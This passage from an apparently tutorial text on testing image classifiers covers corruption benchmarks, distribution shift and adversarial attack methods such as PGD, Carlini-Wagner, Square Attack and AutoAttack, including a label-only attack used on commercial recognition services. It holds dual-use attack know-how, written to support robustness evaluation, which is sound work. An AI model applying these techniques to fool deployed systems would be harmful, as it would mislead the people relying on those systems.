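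The actual scores from 2019 followed the same pattern. ResNet-50, then a common choice of network, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105. Its lower error on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy in general. Some larger networks improved on both measures, and the best of those tested, ResNeXt-101, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

Any network can serve as the reference, so readers have to check which one a paper used. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports an mCE of 62.9 for one model, but it divides by the errors of Gemma-3-12B on a different set of pictures and questions, so that figure can't be compared with ResNeXt-101's 62.2. Even results on ImageNet-C itself may not be strictly comparable, because researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

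### Stability from one frame to the next

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made a companion test, ImageNet-P, which checks whether a network's answer stays the same while a picture changes very slightly. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time, and in others it gradually tilts, brightens or grows. There are ten kinds of change, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

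number of neighbouring frames with different answers / (m × (n − 1)).

Noise frames have no natural order, so the test compares each one with the clean picture instead of the previous frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate. This is a metamorphic test because it never uses the correct label.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between 15.6% of neighbouring frames as pictures changed in scale, or nearly five times on average over 31 frames. Adding batch normalization, a standard training aid, to the network VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted pictures but less stable across frames. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, cut changes of answer by 41% on a version of the test with smaller pictures. A network can therefore become much more stable under ordinary changes and still be vulnerable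 to adversarial examples.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 scores are now far out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-C scores for several large networks trained on huge image collections, each with a simple classifier added on top. The DINOv3 network scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7, DINOv2 24.1 and SigLIP 2 30.0. Lower is better. If these are mean corruption errors, as is usual for this test, DINOv3's score is about a quarter of ResNet-50's 76.7.

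Part of this progress may come from training on pictures that already contain similar corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corruptions in the test, because that would make a network look more robust than it is. They cited earlier work in which training on one kind of blur didn't carry over to other blurs, and supplied four extra corruptions for developers to use while tuning their networks. But training a network on billions of pictures from the web exposes it to blur, noise and JPEG artefacts even if nobody intended it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION-400M, a large web collection.

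One benchmark, built to replace older tests, uses six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical lines. Models' scores varied much more on it than on the older tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. Low scores are hard to interpret, however, because a distortion can be difficult either because it is unfamiliar or because it hides the object.

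Whether it matters that a network was trained on a corruption depends on what its score is meant to show. If a delivery van's camera will produce images with motion blur, the developer wants a network trained to handle motion blur, and the score for that corruption is fair evidence of how it will perform, but poor evidence of how it will handle corruptions absent from its training data.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a mixed record on corrupted images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions and attributes this to their training data. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 such models in 133 settings and found that how bad a picture looks is a poor guide to how much accuracy drops. These are the average accuracy losses for nine of the models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

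| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Mild frosted-glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and elastic distortion. Oddly, mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur, which is a good reason to look at the altered pictures before trusting the severity labels. Some of the other losses may not be errors, because a transformation can change the right answer. A horizontal flip does this for "Which cup is on the left?", and inverted colours do it for "What colour is the car?" For a model that answers questions, the tester has to check each transformation against the question as well as the picture.

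All of these models have freely available weights, but proprietary models do not seem much more robust. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that six proprietary systems lost an average of 11.6 points under strong image noise, while eight open ones lost an average of 11.3. The proprietary systems, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro, were more accurate on clean inputs. One open model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, lost only 3.3 points.

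### Misleading averages and unused pictures

An average over corruption types can hide a type on which the network performs very poorly. *Later Is Better* (2026) gives results for a small image classifier on a different set of corruptions, at the highest severity. On six of them, its accuracy ranged from 18% for images covered in "inverse sparkles" to 64% for images with a checkerboard pattern, with an average of 45%. A report should therefore give the accuracy on the worst type alongside the average.

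A plain average also gives every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs. Suppose a network is 90% accurate in rain and 50% accurate in snow. The plain average is 70%, but a system used on nine rainy days for every snowy one would be right 86% of the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in practice. ImageNet-C only approximates this average, so a tester who knows the real frequencies should use them as weights.

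A model may also seem robust because it barely uses the image. Saxena and colleagues checked for this by removing the images. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder questions that call for more reasoning. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with images and 24.4% without them, so corrupting the images was unlikely to lower its accuracy much. Corruption raised its accuracy by about half a point on average, well within the sampling error for 532 questions.

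### Synthetic corruptions and new photographs

Corruption tests are easy to create because a program makes the altered pictures. Whether they predict failures on unaltered photographs depends on what one wants to predict.

A new test set can be harder than the original even when the photographs are carefully collected in the same way. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the process used to create ImageNet's validation set. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the 10,000 new images, and 3 to 15 points less accurate on a new version of CIFAR-10.

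An obvious suspicion is that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test images. In that case the newest networks should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the original ones. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, the networks' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Researchers call such a systematic difference between two sets of unmodified inputs a natural distribution shift. People do about equally well on the original and new images, so the drop in accuracy is a weakness of the networks.

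The straight line also gives a way to separate robustness from general accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard images, acc₂ its accuracy on the new ones, and β the accuracy on the new ones that is typical of ordinary networks with the same acc₁. By Recht's line, a network that is 80% accurate on the old images should be 68.6% accurate on the new ones. If it reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit a slightly curved line, but the idea is the same.)

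"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" compared 204 networks in 213 test conditions. Among networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on Recht's new images. For adversarial perturbations of limited norm, the correlation was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on Recht's images, accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. Five years later, DINOv3 was still less accurate on the new images (81.4%) than on the old ones (88.4%).

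There are exceptions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced a training method based on synthetic image transformations. Taori and colleagues found that combining it with a similar method gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on pictures of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of objects.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks' average scores under synthetic corruption correlated at 0.759 with their scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. But the researchers did not subtract what clean performance would predict, and a network that is better at street scenes in general tends to score higher on both. The result therefore supports using corruptions to choose between networks, but it does not conflict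 with the finding that extra robustness to corruptions seldom carries over.

The match between synthetic corruptions and real conditions also varied with the weather. Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but synthetic fog was a poor predictor of performance in real fog (0.349), as were brightness changes for night (0.270). Surprisingly, synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than synthetic fog did. Robustness to fog is therefore better tested on photographs of real fog.

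Synthetic corruptions can at least help testers choose which pictures to use in expensive physical tests. Wei and colleagues studied 44 classifiers on photographs of pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures by how low its confidence in the right label fell under synthetic corruption. In the milder conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screens and 45% of those on paper. Ranking by confidence on the clean pictures captured 58% and 36%, and a random choice would capture about 20%. In the harshest printing conditions, the corruption-based ranking was hardly better than chance.

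### Rare failures

Random sampling has a limit that better corruptions cannot remove. If a fraction p of the possible changes to a picture causes an error, the chance that n independent random draws include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is one in a billion and n is a million, the chance of seeing at least one failure is just under 0.1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three billion trials, or three and a half days for a single picture at 10,000 trials a second.

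The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a perfect score. If a million independent trials produce no error, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about three in a million. For a camera that records 30 frames a second, three errors per million frames would mean about one every three hours.

A failure with a true rate of one in a billion would affect that camera about once in 13 months of continuous use, which may be acceptable. A thousand such cameras would together have two or three failures a day. These rates apply only to random changes, not to those an attacker has searched for.

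## Searching for the most damaging small change

A worst-case test has to search the perturbation set, and researchers pose the search in two ways. A fixed-budget search looks for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss the most:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

A smallest-change search looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the answer wrong, however long that turns out to be:

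minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Szegedy and colleagues ran a smallest-change search.

A fixed-budget search either finds an adversarial example for an input or doesn't, so running it over a test set gives an estimate of robust accuracy at that one budget. A smallest-change search gives a distance for each input, and papers usually report the mean or median. These distances also give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. For example, if four images change label at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, robust accuracy is 50% at a budget of 0.03 and 25% at 0.06. Both kinds of search can miss adversarial examples, so the distances and robust accuracies they give are upper estimates.

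### A linear example

For a linear classifier, anyone can solve both problems by hand. Suppose a classifier takes three numbers and answers "yes" when this score is positive:

score = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃

The input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) scores 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, so the answer is "yes", which we assume is correct. The budget allows each value to change by up to 0.05. To lower the score as much as possible, we lower the values with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight. The input becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.25), the score becomes 0.9 − 1.35 + 0.25 = −0.2, and the answer is now "no".

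Moving a value by 0.05 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 0.05 times the size of the weight, so moving all three values lowers it by 0.05 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.3. No other perturbation in the set lowers the score more, because this one moves every value as far as allowed in the harmful direction.

The smallest-change problem reverses the same calculation. The score has to fall by 0.1 to reach the boundary, and a change of ε per value lowers it by 6ε, so the input reaches the boundary at ε = 0.1 / 6 ≈ 0.0167. A slightly larger ε produces a wrong answer.

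Under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to the weight vector and has length 0.1 / √(4 + 9 + 1) ≈ 0.027. It changes the three values by −0.014, +0.021 and −0.007, so the value with the largest weight in magnitude changes the most, whereas the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes all three by the same amount.

### One step along the gradient

A neural network has no single list of weights, but close to any input its loss behaves almost linearly, and the input gradient supplies the weights of that linear approximation. Applying the rule from the example gives the fast gradient sign method:

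x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the input gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. The step goes with the gradient to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as an alternative to the L-BFGS search that needs much less computation. The method takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

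The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by a step of 0.25. They then attacked classifiers with ten labels, including maxout networks, a type of neural network that was among the most accurate at the time.

| Data and classifier | Step ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
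|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 is large, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and people can easily read the altered digits. The researchers had rescaled the pixel values of the CIFAR-10 images, so the step used on them is not comparable with the usual budget of 8/255.

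The linear approximation gets less accurate with distance, and a single long step can end at a less harmful point than one it passed. On some datasets, no step size makes the method fool a network on every image.

### Many small steps

One remedy is to take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Biggio's group used this method against PDF detectors, and Kurakin and colleagues used it on the pictures they printed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established a version with random starting points as the standard search when the perturbation size is limited. This version is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss.

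1. Pick a random point within the budget ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the input gradient at that point and move every value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for any value outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
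5. Start again from other random points, and count the input as a failure if any run ends in a wrong answer.

With Π for the projection, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

For example, suppose a pixel started at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03 and a step of 0.01. If it has reached 0.525 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.535 and the projection brings it back to 0.53. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

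The step size and number of steps must suit the budget. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. These steps can move a pixel by up to 0.4, which is enough to reach either limit from its original value but not to cross the 0.6 between the limits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, they took 7 or 20 steps of 2/255. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network under increasingly thorough searches.

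| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Testing with only the single step would have overstated this network's robustness by at least six percentage points. Searching further would have mattered less on a network without adversarial training, because one step already cut its accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

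To test whether even more starting points would reveal a much more damaging perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, letting every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended far apart, with perturbations nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were almost the same, without extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

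Ten images is a small sample, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist. The conjecture has held up well for their own MNIST network. Later attacks, including one that uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy only to about 88%. The conjecture is less reliable for networks whose gradients don't lead the search toward the points with the highest loss.

### The shortest way to the boundary

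Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, attacked the smallest-change problem by repeating the linear calculation. For a network with two labels and a score f(x) whose sign decides between them, each round adds the perturbation

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²,

which would land exactly on the boundary if the network were linear. It usually isn't, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. With more labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the others and heads for the nearest. At the end it lengthens the perturbation by 2%, to finish just across the boundary instead of on it. An ℓ∞ version divides the score by the summed absolute weights, which is how the example above arrived at 0.0167.

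On a laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network and found perturbations whose ℓ2 length averaged 2.3% of the image's. The search of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds, and its perturbations averaged 2.4%. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%, partly because the method is designed for ℓ∞ and the comparison uses ℓ2. DeepFool chooses each step from a local estimate of the smallest change needed, so it can miss a smaller perturbation.

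Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, spent much more computation on getting close to the true minimum. For a chosen wrong label t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

and the z are the logits. The term g is a margin loss. It measures how far the logit of label t lags behind the highest of the others. If the logits are 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "iguana", and the attack wants "dog", the margin is 4. With κ = 0, g drops to zero as soon as "dog" takes the lead. From then on only the size of the perturbation counts, so the search turns to shrinking it, an advantage that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out in its review of such methods. A larger κ keeps the search going until "dog" leads by κ, which produces examples that the network gets wrong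 more confidently.

The constant c sets the trade-off between the two terms. If it is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, while a value that is too large produces the wrong label but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always worked but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. When they compared different losses, they tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value. They keep pixels between 0 and 1 by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and adjusting w.

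Comparisons disagree about whether DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack finds the smaller change. On the ImageNet network Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner reported an average ℓ2 distance of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for their own re-implementation of DeepFool. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran the Carlini and Wagner code with its default settings against another implementation of DeepFool. On the same type of network, DeepFool's median perturbation was about a sixth shorter. The settings and the implementation evidently matter as much as the method, so a tester who wants the smallest change should run both attacks and keep the smaller perturbation for each image.

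DeepFool needs far less computation than the Carlini and Wagner attack. On ResNet-50, it needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, compared with 16,000 of each.

### Why cross-entropy can stall

The usual training loss, −log pᵧ, also goes by the name cross-entropy. Its input gradient is

−(1 − pᵧ)∇zᵧ + Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where p is a label's share after softmax. Every term contains the share of one or more wrong labels, so the gradient almost disappears when the network is very confident. In exact arithmetic that would not hurt PGD, which uses only the signs. Computers, however, round very small numbers to zero.

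We can see the effect by multiplying the logits 5, 1 and 0 by 100. The network still answers "cat", and its answers to all other pictures stay the same, so it is exactly as robust as before. But the share of "dog" falls from about 2% to roughly 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is zero for every pixel, so PGD stays where it started. An attack that uses the margin between "dog" and "cat" can still move, because the margin's gradient is ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat, which does not involve the shares.

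This can happen without anyone rescaling a network on purpose. Defensive distillation is a training method that had seemed to cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. It increased the average sum of the logits' absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on every image they tried.

Cross-entropy causes a second problem in smallest-change searches, where c balances the loss against the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of this loss as about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the adversarial example.

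They compared seven losses on MNIST with randomly chosen target labels. The margin loss on the logits succeeded every time. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger. The same margin computed from the softmax probabilities succeeded for only 44% of the images. But a margin loss is not always stronger. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 45.8% in 20 steps, while the margin loss lowered it only to 46.8% in 30 steps.

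### Searching without gradients

Many systems return only an answer, perhaps with a score for each label. A tester who has the weights may also want a search that does not use gradients, in case they are uninformative.

The attacker can use gradients from a substitute network and hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. Brendel and colleagues describe a method from Nicolas Papernot's group that needs no training data. The attacker generates synthetic inputs, labels them with the target's outputs, and trains the substitute on them. The method worked on simple images such as MNIST digits, but by 2017 nobody had shown it working on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

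Adversarial examples transfer much better when the substitute closely resembles the network being tested. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, seven steps of PGD on the CIFAR-10 network itself reduced its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Examples made on a separately trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and those made on a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it only to 86.0%. Testing with examples from a dissimilar substitute can therefore make a vulnerable network look almost fully robust.

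If the target reveals its scores, random search works surprisingly well. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start an ℓ∞ search by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers a colour channel by the full budget. Then they repeat a simple trial:

1. Choose a square at a random position in the image.
2. Set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, at random for each colour channel.
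3. Query the network, and keep the change if the right label's lead over the next label has shrunk.

The squares begin at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels on a side in a 224-by-224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule. The shape matters because image networks process their input through small square filters, and a uniform square fills many of them completely. On ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05, the attack needed 73 queries per image on average. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead raised the average to 339.

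The attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3 and 31 on VGG-16, two other ImageNet networks. With a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 0.3% of images for Inception v3 and on practically none for the others. The median for VGG-16 was a single query, so the opening stripes were enough for at least half the images. These were ordinary networks, and the allowed perturbation was about three times the usual 4/255.

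An attacker who sees only the final label cannot tell whether a change has brought the image closer to an error. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts from an error, either random noise that the network labels differently from the original or a picture of the desired wrong class. Each round moves the image a little in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original constant, then moves it slightly towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Like Lowd and Meek's spammers, the attack begins by finding the boundary, then follows it until the image can get no closer to the original. It adjusts its step size so that about half of the random moves succeed, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

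On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were larger than DeepFool's and smaller than Carlini and Wagner's. But the attack needed 1.2 million forward passes per image to converge on ResNet-50. At 1,000 forward passes a second, one image takes 20 minutes and 10,000 images take more than four months. An attacker who only needs the change to be barely visible can stop much sooner.

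The same attack worked on two commercial services from Clarifai that recognised brands and celebrities. The researchers used only the name that each service returned. Most of the perturbations were larger than those for the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

Later label-only attacks mainly try to use fewer queries. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes RayS as replacing the continuous search for the nearest boundary with a discrete one, without estimating gradients. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the image and, if only one gives a wrong label, keeps that one. This avoids measuring the exact distance to the boundary in each direction.

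### One change for most images

The searches described so far compute a new perturbation for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's answer on most images. They go through a collection of images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, they leave v alone. If not, they use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that changes the label, add it to v, and project v back into the budget. They repeat passes through the collection until v changes enough of the labels.

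They computed the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, limiting its ℓ∞ norm to 10/255, then added it to the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in the search.

| Network | Labels changed by its own v | Labels changed by the v made for VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% |
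| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% |

These percentages count every changed prediction, including those for images the network had already misclassified, so they are not error rates. They are still high for one nearly invisible pattern. Even a v computed from 500 images, fewer than one per label, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions. Processing the images in a different order produced a quite different v that also worked. Many of the altered images received the same few labels, which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of the input space.

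An attacker who can add a fixed pattern v to a camera's picture can compute it beforehand, without knowing what the camera will see. A tester can apply the same precomputed pattern to a whole test set with only one forward pass per image, but the resulting estimate of robust accuracy will usually be too high because the pattern is not fitted to any one image.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 testers could choose from dozens of attacks, most with settings that needed tuning for each network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four of them, with all settings fixed, into a package called AutoAttack. An input counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks.

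Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole set, and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

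DLR = −(zᵧ − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 5, 1 and 0 it is −4/5 = −0.8, and for 500, 100 and 0 it is −400/500, again −0.8. Rescaling a network therefore has no effect on it. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one wrong label at a time and tries the nine with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than using automatic step sizes did. Over 43 networks, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the logit ratio.

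The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change using linear approximations of the boundary, as DeepFool does. It also targets nine wrong labels, one at a time. The fourth component, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries. Each component does well on some network where others do badly, as these accuracies show.

| Defence and data | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
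|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Neural level sets, MNIST | 99.1% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 97.4% |

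The cross-entropy attack barely reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained with neural level sets, which was 81.3% on unaltered images, because nearly all the gradients had rounded to zero. The output of the k-winners-take-all network jumps abruptly as the input changes, and FAB found no adversarial examples for it. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did best on that network and on all nine MNIST networks in the study. The logit-ratio attack was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best single attack, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some network. The attacks also succeed on different images, so a network's accuracy against all four combined is often lower than its accuracy against any one of them.

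Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that always give the same answer to the same input. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the network's developers had obtained from 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

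They also tested networks with a random component, averaging 20 gradient computations at each step to cancel out most of the randomness. They left out FAB for these networks because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the right answer. All nine results were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

An image that survives every attack in the standard version of AutoAttack takes 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack. That is far less computation than the 16,000 forward and backward passes of the Carlini and Wagner attack. The number of target labels is fixed at nine, so ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, needs no more steps than CIFAR-10, with ten. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest attack possible. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten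 restarts against the k-winners-take-all network, the network's accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half its accuracy under standard AutoAttack.

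## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

A failed attack may mean only that the search was too weak. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a developer has to show that no attack works, which a few failed attacks cannot do. Suppose 10 of every 100 new defences work, and the developers' own attacks miss the weakness in half of the other 90. Then 55 defences look robust, but only 10 of them, or 18%, are. These figures are invented, but later re-tests suggest they are not too pessimistic.

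### Gradient masking and its remedies

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons an attack misses adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines it as occurring when the gradient near an input does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

The linear classifier with the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ shows how easily an attack can fail on a model that isn't robust. Changing each value by 0.05 turned the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) into (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) and the answer from "yes" to "no". If the developer rounds every value to two decimal places before computing the score, the altered input still gets the answer "no", because its values already have two decimal places. But rounding removes the effect of a tiny change, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point to find this adversarial example.

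In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced masked gradients to three sources and gave a remedy for each.

Gradients can be broken, meaning that they do not exist or are wrong. Rounding and JPEG compression have this effect, and so can numerical accidents. One defence computed log(exp(z)), which equals z on paper but made the gradients unstable on a computer. The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. If a step g, such as compression, returns nearly the same image it received, the stand-in can be "do nothing", which gives

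∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, this restores the gradient (2, −3, 1), and a single step finds the adversarial example. In general, each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well or not at all.

Gradients can also be random. Some defences add noise, resize the image by a random amount or switch off parts of the network at random, so a step that helps against one random draw may not help against the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over n draws r₁ … rₙ:

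∇ E[fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇fᵣᵢ(x)

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of n, so 25 draws reduce it to a fifth.

Finally, gradients can vanish or explode when a defence runs a computation many times and feeds each output back in, for example to "purify" an image. The gradient is then a product with one factor per round. If each of 100 rounds shrinks it by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains, and if each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables, writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the purifier g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z and doesn't need to differentiate through the repeated computation.

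### Defensive distillation

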